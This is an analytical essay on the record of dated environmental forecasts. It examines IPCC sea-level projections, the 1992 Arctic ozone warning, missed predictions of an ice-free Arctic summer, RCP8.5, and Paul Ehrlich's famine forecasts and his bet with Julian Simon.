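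### West Antarctica in the 2007 report

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it would raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over centuries to millennia. In 2001 the IPCC judged that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disappear after that. New measurements then showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many changed their minds about the ice sheet's future.

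The authors of the 2007 report therefore had a problem. They could calculate the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers reasonably well, but no model could reliably simulate how fast the ice sheets would flow into the sea. Brysse and colleagues describe four options:

- The authors could use the existing ice-sheet models and add a warning about their flaws. They decided against this because ice flow was the very thing that the models got wrong.
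- They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all. They considered it, but most of this research was too new to have passed peer review.
- They could leave out any acceleration in ice flow and present the result as a probable lower limit. They considered this too.
- They could leave out any acceleration and publish the result as a range. This is what they did, with a small allowance for ice flow continuing at the rate already observed.

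The IPCC's published range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres. A note said the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and elsewhere the report said there was no consensus on the long-term future of the Antarctic ice. The range therefore applied only if ice flow did not speed up. But many readers took it as an unconditional forecast, and journalists reported that the IPCC had reduced its estimate. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

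Missing physics explains why the authors could not calculate the acceleration. It does not explain as well why they rejected the third option, calling the range a lower limit, since that required no new physics and would have left the numbers unchanged. But it would have meant judging that the ice was unlikely to slow down again, and some experts still thought it might.

Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, defended the choice at the time. Many people had wanted the authors to extrapolate, he said, but "we dug our heels in" because the authors did not know enough to give an answer. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may have been the best judgement with the information available. But they think it equally plausible that the report's authors were too cautious, and say that refusing to give any estimate may be "the ultimate version of under-prediction".

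The same research group has given two accounts of what happened inside the IPCC, and they don't fit together well. In Scientific American, members of the group wrote that the wish to speak with one voice was strong in the debate over the West Antarctic ice sheet. They said everyone agreed that the sheet would probably disintegrate eventually, if not soon, so the IPCC authors reported a distant risk. But *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) says the 2007 report gave no West Antarctic projection at all, short-term or long-term. The scientists interviewed for the paper agreed that new data were the main reason, and never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They could have felt that pressure without mentioning it, but the group has published more on this case than on any other, and its own interviews support the consensus explanation only weakly.

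O'Reilly and colleagues put more weight on how the IPCC organised the work. It had recruited new writing teams and changed the report's structure, which made an already uncertain question harder to settle. Scientists working on other parts of the same report handled similar disagreements differently. Those writing about climate sensitivity published the full range of plausible values with their probabilities, and another working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level. All these scientists shared the same norms and worked for the same institution, so norms and a general demand for consensus cannot be the whole explanation.

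Judith Curry, a climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, reproduced long passages of the study on her blog. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she found no misconduct by the scientists. She blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report, followed by a failure in 2007 to explain how much the uncertainty had grown. By her explanation, a panel with no aversion to drama can still understate a danger if it is overconfident in a poor model.

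### The ozone hole that did not form

The ozone layer blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. In January 1992, NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone, above the Arctic. On 3 February the agency announced that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could develop there that spring.

The chemistry was sound, but the amount of ozone lost also depended on the weather. Some of the key reactions happen on cloud particles that form high in the atmosphere only in extreme cold. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds did not form and the Arctic lost less ozone than the scientists had feared.

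In response, an editorial in the conservative *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf and trying to create a panic for ideological reasons. The *Wall Street Journal* called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility, and a scientist at another government agency compared it to the story of Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

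In 2013, Brysse and colleagues used the episode to show that scientists suffer for raising false alarms. They knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. But Eugene Linden made a similar complaint in the *New York Times* in 2019, and the IPCC's critics in 2007 included scientists who thought its sea-level range was too low. Scientists therefore also face pressure not to understate danger, although nobody seems to have documented a case in which that pressure changed how an agency announced its findings.

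The ozone case is good evidence that criticism can make scientists more cautious, but weak evidence that this caution leads them to understate dangers. NASA said it would be more cautious after it came under attack, but Brysse and colleagues do not identify any later NASA forecast that was too mild as a result. In early 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic developed an ozone hole comparable to those seen in some years over Antarctica. A forecaster who had become too timid after 1992 might have failed to warn of it, but they do not report whether anyone failed to. The original warning also counts slightly against the hypothesis, since NASA's scientists made a dramatic announcement before the observations were complete.

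### Attacks from one side

James Hansen gave his own explanation in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He had testified in a carmakers' lawsuit against California's air regulator and said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed publicly. Hansen could not do so on the spot, although his private conversations and emails with relevant scientists had suggested that many were deeply worried.

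James Hansen blamed this understatement on what he called the "John Mercer effect". After Mercer warned in a 1978 paper that West Antarctica's ice might collapse, Hansen noticed that other scientists treated those who called the paper alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also believed that cautious scientists found it easier to get funding. When Hansen and his colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research and criticised the paper.

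Hansen admitted that he could not prove any of this, and he had an interest in it, because if his colleagues were too timid to speak, their silence did not count against his forecast. His most useful evidence came from a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most people there would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably under way. They objected to Hansen telling Congress what they were reluctant to say themselves. Nobody held the ballot, but this suggests that scientists privately believed more than they said in public.

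Hansen's own figures show what a less reticent forecast could look like. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that their contribution would double every decade. Nine decades of doubling give

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres,

or about 5 metres by 2095. He conceded that he could not show the doubling time to be right, but was confident that the method was far better than assuming a steady rate. Three quarters of the rise would come after 2075, so early measurements provide only a weak test. Hansen did not want the IPCC to publish such numbers. He thought that caution gave its reports their authority, and proposed that the US National Academy of Sciences write a separate report in plain language.

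Attacks can also change a scientific consensus without frightening anyone, as Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) describe in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*. If well-funded critics attack every alarming finding and leave the reassuring ones alone, weak but reassuring findings escape scrutiny. Scientists who try to be fair to both sides will then give the reassuring findings more credit than they deserve.

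The idea came from a study of American forests by the historian Paul Hirt. The timber industry hired skilled experts to challenge any research that might have reduced logging, but nobody challenged the optimistic estimates as vigorously. The official figures for how much timber companies could cut sustainably ended up more than twice as high as later research considered credible. The theory therefore predicts that a consensus will lean away from whichever side attracts the most criticism, so a field whose critics mainly attacked complacency should lean toward alarm.

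Freudenburg and Muselli tested the theory on climate change by looking at news reports of new research. They chose the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* because an earlier study had found that these newspapers exaggerated the scientific doubt about global warming. If even these newspapers mostly reported findings worse than the consensus, the consensus was probably too mild. The researchers searched four months of each year from 1998 to 2002, and four months of 2008. They chose the hottest and coldest months because editors find climate stories most topical then. After removing editorials and policy stories, they had 137 articles.

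| What the article reported | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than scientists had thought | 117 | 85% |
| About as expected | 15 | 11% |
| Not as bad as scientists had thought | 5 | 4% |

Articles with worse news outnumbered those with better news by about 23 to 1. The share of worse news was similar in the two periods, and similar between reports of observed changes and reports of consequences such as threats to species.

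That ratio probably reflects how newspapers choose stories more than it reflects errors in the consensus. Freudenburg and Muselli noted that surprising findings get more attention than expected ones, which would inflate both the top and bottom rows of the table. But if editors also prefer bad news to good, the top row will grow much more. The argument that these newspapers were biased toward doubt is weaker than it looks, because, as the researchers explained, science reporters usually write the stories about new findings, while political reporters cover the policy disputes in which industry-backed critics appear. The newspapers could therefore exaggerate alarm in their science stories and doubt in their policy stories.

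The later temperature record is another reason not to take the ratio at face value. The IPCC's 2001 report projected too little warming, but its 2007 report projected slightly too much. If the consensus of those years had been as lopsided as the newspaper articles, both projections should have been too low. This check is only partial, because most of the articles were about consequences rather than temperature. Freudenburg and Muselli described their test as an initial one and asked for further tests using different methods.

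### Social caution or missing physics?

Most of the direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from one network of researchers. *Discerning Experts*, published in 2019 by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five others, examined assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the Antarctic ice sheet. The team conducted 47 interviews with 42 scientists between 2009 and 2011, according to Stewart's (2021) review of the book. In Scientific American, the team reported finding the same pattern of understatement in all three cases, but no fraud and no reason to doubt assessments overall. They cautioned that determining whether social pressures caused a particular underestimate requires examining it closely.

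Stewart mainly criticized the book for making sweeping claims about science and policy from only three case studies. The book also adds less support for the 2013 paper than its later date suggests, because Brysse, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, who wrote the paper, also helped write the book, and two of the book's three cases are in the paper. They chose all three cases knowing how the science had developed. Someone who searched as hard for false alarms would find some, including the 1992 ozone warning.

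Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues in an interview that both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought scientists had become more careful after the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report. But playing down an extreme possibility is not always a mistake. Brysse and colleagues complained that the IPCC's 2007 report gave little attention to a study that put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 8 °C at nearly 5 per cent. Unless its later range of 2 to 5 °C is badly wrong, the IPCC was right not to dwell on 8 °C.

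The simplest rival explanation is that the models were missing some of the physics. A modeller who cannot represent a process usually leaves it out, which in effect assumes that it does nothing. The IPCC's early projections left out thawing permafrost, which adds to warming, and accelerating ice flow, which raises sea levels. These omissions would have made the projections too mild even if every scientist involved had preferred dramatic results.

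Oreskes suggested in Scientific American in 2022 that the two explanations might be connected, because scientists who have absorbed years of accusations of hype may unconsciously build models that are too conservative. This is possible but hard to reconcile with the hot models that fed into the IPCC's 2021 report. Any restraint in that case came from the IPCC, which adjusted for these models, rather than from the modellers.

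Several kinds of evidence could separate a social bias from a modelling gap:

- **Private estimates.** Higher figures in anonymous surveys than in signed reports would point to social caution.
- **Blind review.** An experimenter could send reviewers two versions of a paper with identical methods, one finding rapid ice loss and the other finding little. Reviewers who demand more evidence from the first are applying a higher bar to drama.
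- **Assessments against individual papers.** Both can draw on the same physics, so a consistent gap between them would point to the assessment process. The gap in upper figures for sea level fits this, but journals may also favour striking results.
- **What happens when the physics improves.** A modelling gap should shrink as scientists add the missing processes, whereas a social bias should persist.

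The last comparison currently favours missing physics as the explanation, at least for sea level. Scientists had begun to include changes in ice flow by the time the IPCC made its 2013 projections, and in Camargo's test those projections no longer understated the effect of melting ice. By 2021 the IPCC was also publishing low-likelihood, high-impact cases for sea level beside its main projections, much as critics of the 2007 report had wanted. Criticism from scientists such as Oppenheimer and Rahmstorf may have encouraged this change. If so, social caution did affect the 2007 report, but it came from reporting practices that the IPCC was able to change.

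## What became of dated warnings about climate catastrophe?

In 2007, a team led by the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski predicted that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer sea ice by 2013. It did not, and later dates from Maslowski and others also passed without an ice-free summer. These forecasts were far too alarming, but the same field also understated the melting of the ice sheets when the IPCC left accelerating ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level range.

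In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and how people communicate them. They noted that apocalyptic forecasts have no earlier cases to learn from and are "observed only in their failure". If civilisation ended on the predicted date, nobody would be left to record that the forecast was right, so a list of apocalyptic forecasts whose dates have passed can contain only misses.

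Suppose fifty people each give the same global collapse a 2 per cent chance of happening by 2020, and they are right about the odds. There is a 98 per cent chance that no collapse happens by then and a critic can list fifty failed predictions. That list would discredit people who had called the collapse certain, but it is almost no evidence against people who gave it a small chance. Warnings of lesser events, such as an Arctic summer without ice, are a fairer test because people will be around to check them whether or not the events happen.

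### The ice-free Arctic summer

Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice remains, because thick ice along the coasts of Canada and Greenland should outlast the rest. Maslowski, who works at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California, once gave his forecast as a projection, telling the Canadian newspaper Nunatsiaq News that all the ice would melt in ten years "if it melts at the rate it has been". George's report of the interview, *Welcome to the final meltdown*, omitted that condition from its headline, "Summer sea ice will vanish in 10 years".

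Some of the warnings came directly from scientists rather than newspapers. In August 2008 Maslowski said that the data gave "a very clear indication" that the Arctic would lose its summer ice in five years, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Meltdown in the Arctic is speeding up* (2008). In the same article Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, said the models that predicted the ice would last only a few more years were probably correct. The most important of those models was Maslowski's, so Wadhams's view was not an independent forecast.

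By 2011 Maslowski's team had moved the date to 2016, "plus or minus three years", partly because they had added data on ice thickness. He told the BBC, in *New warning on Arctic sea ice melt*, that he was not trying to be alarmist but wanted policymakers to realise there was a chance the summer ice could be gone by the end of the decade. "A chance" can't be scored without a number, but the 2008 statement was a dated forecast and it was wrong.

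Wadhams was more definite. *Arguing over when the Arctic ocean will be ice-free* (Payne, 2012) quotes a 2012 email to the *Guardian* in which he wrote that he had predicted a collapse "in 2015-16", after which August and September would be ice-free. He also gave the 2016 date to a parliamentary committee. In August 2016, with the ice still there, he told the *Observer* that the central Arctic would be clear in "summer 2017 or 2018". He expected about a million square kilometres to remain elsewhere, in "nooks and crannies", so he was using roughly the standard definition of ice-free.

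Other scientists reviewed that interview in Science Feedback's *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016). Ed Hawkins, a British climate scientist, listed earlier forecasts Wadhams had made in the press. In 2011 Wadhams predicted ice-free conditions by 2015, in 2012 by 2015 or 2016, and in 2013 no later than 2015. He kept moving the date as it approached, but never put it more than about four years away.

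None of these dates was close. In September 2026 the ice shrank to 4.6 million square kilometres, more than four times the ice-free threshold, according to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026). That tied for the tenth-lowest minimum in the satellite record, and the record low was set in 2012. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) reports that scientists project at least one essentially ice-free summer by mid-century. Maslowski and Wadhams may therefore have been right about the event, but Maslowski's original date was at least 13 years too early.

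### How a trend became a date

Maslowski's team explained the calculation behind the 2016 date in a review article, *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, 2012). They estimated that autumn ice volume had fallen by 1,120 cubic kilometres a year between 1996 and 2007, and that less than 9,000 cubic kilometres was left in autumn 2007. Dividing the volume by the rate gives about eight years, but the team wrote nine, which led to their date of "2016 ± 3 years".

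The answer depends heavily on which years go into the trend. The article also gave trends for other periods, calculated with the team's regional ice model. Applying each of them to the same 9,000 cubic kilometres gives very different dates:

| Years used for the trend | Change in volume per year (km³) | Ice gone by |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | +109 | Never |
| 1979–2004 | −343 | 2033 |
| 1996–2004 | −1,636 | 2013 |
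| 1996–2007 | −1,120 | 2015 |

A forecaster who used the whole model record would have expected the ice to last about twenty years longer than one who used only its last eight years. The starting volume was also unusual, because it came from just after the record melt of 2007, which the team attributed largely to the weather. The team gave the trend a standard deviation of 2,353 cubic kilometres a year, more than twice the trend. If that figure is the uncertainty in the trend, the ice could have been growing, and a margin of three years was much too narrow.

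The team had reason to try extrapolation, because the climate models of the time were on average about 30 years behind the observed decline in September ice, so their later dates also looked unreliable. Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center agreed that the models had shortcomings and thought the summer ice could disappear as early as 2030, but he called an ice-free summer by 2016 "extremely unlikely". The team acknowledged that their estimate was highly uncertain and called it a lower bound on the range of possible dates.

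Wadhams probably used a similar method. Payne thought Wadhams had extended a trend in ice-volume estimates from the University of Washington. Axel Schweiger, one of the scientists who produced those estimates, did not think the rapid recent melting justified replacing climate models with extrapolation. "I don't extrapolate the growth rate of my teenage children," he said. Ted Scambos, also of the snow and ice centre, expected the last 2 million square kilometres to melt more slowly because the ice there was thicker.

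Many other researchers gave later dates for an ice-free Arctic summer. A conference abstract, *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?* (ARCUS), compared two early estimates, 2012 and 2013, with one of 2037 that had a standard deviation of ten years. Carbon Brief's *Arctic summers could be nearly ice free by 2050* describes another method, based on how often summers of extreme melting occur, which gave 2028 if they came every five years. The missed dates came from the early end of a wide range, and several ice scientists objected to them before those years arrived.

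### How the press reported the 2016 date

In December 2013 a *Guardian* blog carried the headline "US Navy predicts summer ice free Arctic by 2016" and gave the impression that the date came from a sophisticated new computer model. In *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?* (Pidcock 2013), Maslowski said that this was not "the US Navy prediction" and that the date came from extending past trends. He added that his team had not yet used the new model to predict an ice-free summer.

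Maslowski's correction is hard to reconcile with the BBC's 2011 report, which presented 2016 as the result of a new model his team had built partly to answer criticism of the 2013 date. Its readers would have thought a better method had confirmed the early forecast, but by his later account the 2016 date was another extrapolation.

Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists. The media may favour non-scientists because they sound certain, rather than out of hostility to science. This is a correlation, and people who sound certain may also be more famous or better at publicity. But it suggests that people who learn about climate change from widely shared forecasts will see a more alarming selection than scientists produce.

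Predictions that miss their dates can also discredit scientists who never endorsed them. Patrick Grenier, one of the reviewers of Wadhams's interview, worried that people would distrust the whole scientific community when spectacular predictions failed. Rode and Fischbeck argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. One possible reason is that when scientists all seem to agree, the public may blame all of them for one person's mistake.

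### Fifty million refugees by 2010

In 1995 the British environmentalist Norman Myers estimated that the world had at least 25 million environmental refugees, and said the number could double by 2010. He counted people who could no longer make a secure living because of drought, soil erosion, deforestation and similar problems, often combined with poverty and population pressure. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) later published an online map showing 50 million *climate* refugees by 2010. UNEP had attributed the total to climate change, although Myers had attributed it to many causes.

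No recognisable wave of 50 million climate refugees had appeared by the end of 2010, and UNEP took the map down in 2011 after journalists asked where the refugees were. The map's claim failed. Myers's own forecast had a date and a number, but it is harder to score because it had no agreed way of counting. International law defines refugees as people fleeing persecution, so no official count of environmental refugees exists. Most people who leave failing farmland have several reasons to go, and many move within their own country. An analyst could therefore get a total far above or far below 50 million by changing the definition.

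### A worst case called "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is the highest of the four main scenarios that climate modellers used for the IPCC's fifth report. Its name refers to a forcing of 8.5 W/m² by 2100, about 2.3 times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The researchers who designed it assumed a fast-growing population, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was a projection based on those assumptions, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", which implied that the world was heading for it.

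As early as 2015, *Manufacturing climate nightmares*, on the blog Fabius Maximus, criticized people for often calling a worst case "business as usual" and basing their most frightening predictions on it. The label was common among careful scientists too. When Alexis Berg and Kyle Armour corrected Wadhams in 2016, both described the models' mid-century date for an ice-free Arctic as the result under "business-as-usual" emissions. They did not name the scenario, but it was probably RCP8.5, in which case even they were assuming that emissions would follow the highest path.

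Expectations of warming have since fallen. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, cites a growing body of research that projects 2 to 3 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. He criticises researchers who study extreme climate risks for citing an upper estimate of 3.9 °C, based on data from 2015, when an analysis of data from 2021 gave 2.9 °C. The scientists who designed the newest set of scenarios have dropped the 8.5 path. They wrote in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* that such extremes "have become implausible", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The climate change house of cards is finally collapsing*. That headline goes too far, because the scientists changed their view of future emissions, and this does not show that climate models miscalculate the effect of greenhouse gases.

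In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 as still useful because it closely matched the total carbon dioxide emitted since 2005. The match was real, but the scenarios differ little in their early years, so it is weak evidence about 2100. An extreme scenario is also useful in experiments because its large forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variability, but that doesn't justify calling RCP8.5 the expected future.

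Another defence is that the world avoided this path because governments acted, which would make the forecast self-defeating. In September 2026 leading climate scientists credited climate policies with preventing catastrophic warming, according to Shellenberger (2026), in *Caught Pushing An Apocalyptic Scenario They Knew Couldn't Occur*. Shellenberger, a longstanding critic of climate activism, replies that the world was never going to follow the high-emissions path. The dispute depends on how much coal the world would have burned without those policies. If subsidies and regulations made clean energy cheap enough to replace much of that coal, the scientists are at least partly right. If coal use would have levelled off anyway, "business as usual" was a bad forecast of emissions.

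### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on limiting warming to 1.5 °C. In the scenarios that kept warming at or near that level, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were about 45 per cent lower than in 2010. Because 2030 was 12 years away, newspapers and campaigners announced that there were 12 years left to save the planet, and some people took this as a forecast that the world would end in 2030.

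The IPCC gave 2030 as a deadline for action, not a forecast of collapse. The consequences of missing it could come later, so a 2030 without catastrophe would not prove the IPCC wrong. The test is whether warming passes 1.5 °C if emissions don't fall in time.

This reply is a better defense of the IPCC than of the slogan. "Save the planet" implies that the planet would be beyond saving after 12 years, whereas the IPCC described risks that grow with each additional fraction of a degree. A campaigner who says it will be too late after 2030 has predicted a point of no return by a specific date, and critics can fairly hold her to it.

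The IPCC's projected dates for 1.5 °C of warming may have been too late. In 2018 it expected warming to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if the rate of warming stayed the same. Foster and Rahmstorf's more recent estimate is about 2030, at the early end of that range.

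## How wrong were the population-bomb forecasts?

The population-bomb movement brought alarming, dated forecasts to a mass audience, and the main ones missed by a wide margin. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford University, wrote that the world would suffer famines in the 1970s in which "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes governments launched. He added that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".

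Before Ehrlich, the brothers William and Paul Paddock made a similar forecast in their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!* Ehrlich quoted them in his own book, so the two forecasts were not fully independent.

Ehrlich's book sold over 2 million copies, and he appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026). In his first long appearance, in February 1970, he told viewers that hundreds of millions of people were about to starve.

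### How the forecasts changed

Ehrlich revised the book in 1971, moving the mass starvation from the 1970s to "the 1970s and 1980s" but leaving the forecast number of deaths unchanged. He also added a more specific forecast of at least 10 million deaths from starvation in every year of the 1970s. In 1968 he had cited an estimate that at least 3.5 million people would starve that year.

Ehrlich wrote in both editions that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", so the deadline moved from 1977 in the first to 1980 in the second.

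His forecast for India disappeared from the section on food. In 1968 he had ridiculed an Indian official's hope that the country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected this by then, "if ever". But the experts he quoted in support were more careful, and their forecasts did not justify "if ever". Raymond Ewell thought India could not feed another 200 million people by 1980 but might manage it by 1990. Louis Bean gave odds of two to one that Indian grain production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years.

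Ehrlich was often bolder in the press. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, in Air & Space/Smithsonian, quotes this interview and a 1969 magazine article in which he wrote that most victims of the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born. Vox reports that he also predicted that 65 million Americans would die of famine between 1980 and 1989, and that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be "a small group of impoverished islands" with some 70 million hungry inhabitants.

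He could also be more guarded. In a CBS broadcast of December 1970, which Retro Report has republished, he said that if population growth, pollution and the exploitation of poor countries all continued, he found it very difficult to picture things holding together for "more than another decade or so". That is closer to a projection, since it depends on several conditions and describes no outcome precise enough to score. But a viewer who had heard him say that the end would come within 15 years could easily have thought he was repeating that forecast.

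### Were the scenarios predictions?

The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich described as "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, famine in China and a war in Thailand lead to nuclear strikes, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends with a nuclear war in 1980 that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which Ehrlich introduced as cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, the Pope approves abortion and contraception, and perhaps half a billion people starve before the worst is over in 1985.

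Ehrlich was right to complain when critics quoted the nuclear wars in his scenarios as predictions. However, his disclaimer covered less than he later suggested, because he went on to say that the scenarios described "the kinds of disasters that will occur", which is a prediction. He also challenged readers to invent a more optimistic scenario than his cheerful one, which he thought already required more maturity than the United States was likely to show.

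An analyst can therefore score Ehrlich's scenarios as a range, in which at least one should resemble what happened. None of them did, since even the mildest had about a hundred times as many deaths from starvation as the famines of the 1970s caused.

Ehrlich made outright predictions elsewhere in the book, and the disclaimer about the scenarios does not apply to them. He wrote in the prologue that hundreds of millions of people would starve, and in the section on food that "there will be famines", although he admitted that their exact scale was hard to guess.

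### What happened to hunger and death rates

| Forecast | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people starve in the 1970s | 1968 | Famines killed 4 to 5 million people in the 1970s |
| The world death rate rises substantially | 1968 | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| India is not self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever" | 1968 | India was self-sufficient in grain by 1974 |
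| The planet loses its capacity to support humanity by 1985 | 1970 | Life expectancy rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023 |

The count of famine deaths comes from the British economist Stephen Devereux, and Air & Space/Smithsonian calls it widely accepted. War caused most of the deaths. The death rates and life expectancy appear in *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, but the figures are standard.

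Famines account for only some of the deaths from hunger, so Ehrlich could reasonably object to counting famine deaths alone. He pointed out in 1968 that hungry people often grow weak and die of disease, and that these deaths attract little notice. But the 3.5 million deaths a year that he cited already included many of this kind. At that rate, 35 million people would have died during the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions he forecast.

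The world death rate is a better test because it includes deaths from all causes. Two hundred million extra deaths over ten years would have meant 20 million a year in a world of about 4 billion people, or 5 per 1,000. That would have raised the death rate from about 12 per 1,000 to about 17, but it fell. A younger population can lower the death rate without anyone living longer, but life expectancy, which doesn't depend on the population's age mix, also rose.

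Large famines were more common before Ehrlich's book than after it. Six famines in the 50 years before the book each killed more than a million people, according to a list Econlib takes from *Famine*, by the historian Cormac Ó Gráda. The worst since then, in North Korea from 1995 to 2000, killed between 600,000 and 1 million. Ó Gráda includes war or government policy, such as China's Great Leap Forward, among the causes of five of the six earlier famines. Ehrlich expected famine when population outgrew the food supply, and he may have gone wrong because politics was at least part of the cause of most of the worst modern famines.

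Food also became more plentiful. Farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s, according to Reason. About one person in four was hungry when the book appeared, and about one in ten half a century later, according to UN figures in Air & Space/Smithsonian. The number of hungry people fell much less, from nearly 900 million (a quarter of 3.5 billion) to about 800 million (a tenth of 8 billion), because the population more than doubled.

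Ehrlich erred partly by reading too much into a short run of bad years. He believed that population growth had begun to outpace food production in poor countries around 1958, and his most dramatic evidence was the poor harvests of 1965 and 1966. He wrote that each person on Earth had 2 per cent less to eat in 1966. The next year's harvest was expected to raise food per person by 5 or 6 per cent, but he attributed this largely to good weather. The two poor harvests could also have been luck. Maslowski's team made a similar mistake when they extended about a decade of rapid ice loss to reach their 2016 date for an ice-free Arctic summer.

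Ehrlich recognised this kind of error in others. He mocked optimists who saw every dip in birth rates as the end of the population explosion, comparing them to someone who expects spring because the temperature has risen from five below zero to three below.

### The head count was about right

Ehrlich was right that the population was growing very fast. He gave a doubling time of about 37 years. Starting from the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968, that rate gives

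3.5 billion × 2^(32 ÷ 37) ≈ 6.4 billion

people in 2000, when the actual number was about 6.1 billion. The same calculation became less accurate as birth rates fell. For 2026 it gives 10.4 billion, about a quarter more than the 8.3 billion people alive today.

Simple extrapolation also worked for the largest countries. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that China's growth in the 1960s implied a population of over 1 billion by 2000, and China did reach that. Ewell expected India to add 200 million people in 13 years. India had added most of them by its 1981 census, which counted about 683 million people, and Ewell was wrong only in thinking that the country could not feed them.

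Population size is harder to forecast over longer periods. In 2018 a historian in The Conversation cited UN projections of 9.8 billion people in 2050 and 11.2 billion in 2100. Reason reports that by 2024 the UN expected the population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080 and then fall. Nobody can score either projection yet, but the change shows how much they depend on assumptions about birth rates.

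Ehrlich used the growth rates in his book to argue that such fast growth could not continue, so their accuracy does not make his own forecast any better. He argued that growth would have to end either because people had fewer children or because famine, disease or war killed more of them, and he thought it was too late to avoid many of those deaths. In his cheerful scenario, governments plan for a world population of 2 billion in 2025. Extrapolating the growth of the 1960s gave nearly the right population for 2000 because the famines he predicted did not happen.

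### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Ehrlich bet against the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. Ehrlich and two other scientists, John Holdren and John Harte, chose a $1,000 basket of metals, with $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

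The terms were riskier for Simon. *Better lucky than good*, an article on the finance of the bet, treats his position as a short sale, a way of profiting from falling prices. Ehrlich's side could lose no more than $1,000, because prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. Simon had first proposed a stake of $10,000, and Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* points out that he saved his opponents more than $5,000 by cutting it.

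Reason says the prices fell by more than 50 per cent, while *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) says 36 per cent. Inflation probably explains the gap. The cheque, for $576, was about 58 per cent of the original $1,000. But US consumer prices rose by nearly 60 per cent over the decade, so $1,000 in 1980 was worth about $1,590 in 1990, and $576 is 36 per cent of that.

Simon's win, which his admirers often cite as proof that resources are not running out, depended on when the bet started. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of these 98 bets (61 per cent), with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, and 59 per cent of bets lasting 25 years. The real bet took place in one of the 15 worst decades for the person betting on rising prices. Kiel and colleagues reached the same conclusion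 in the 2010 journal version, with data to 2008.

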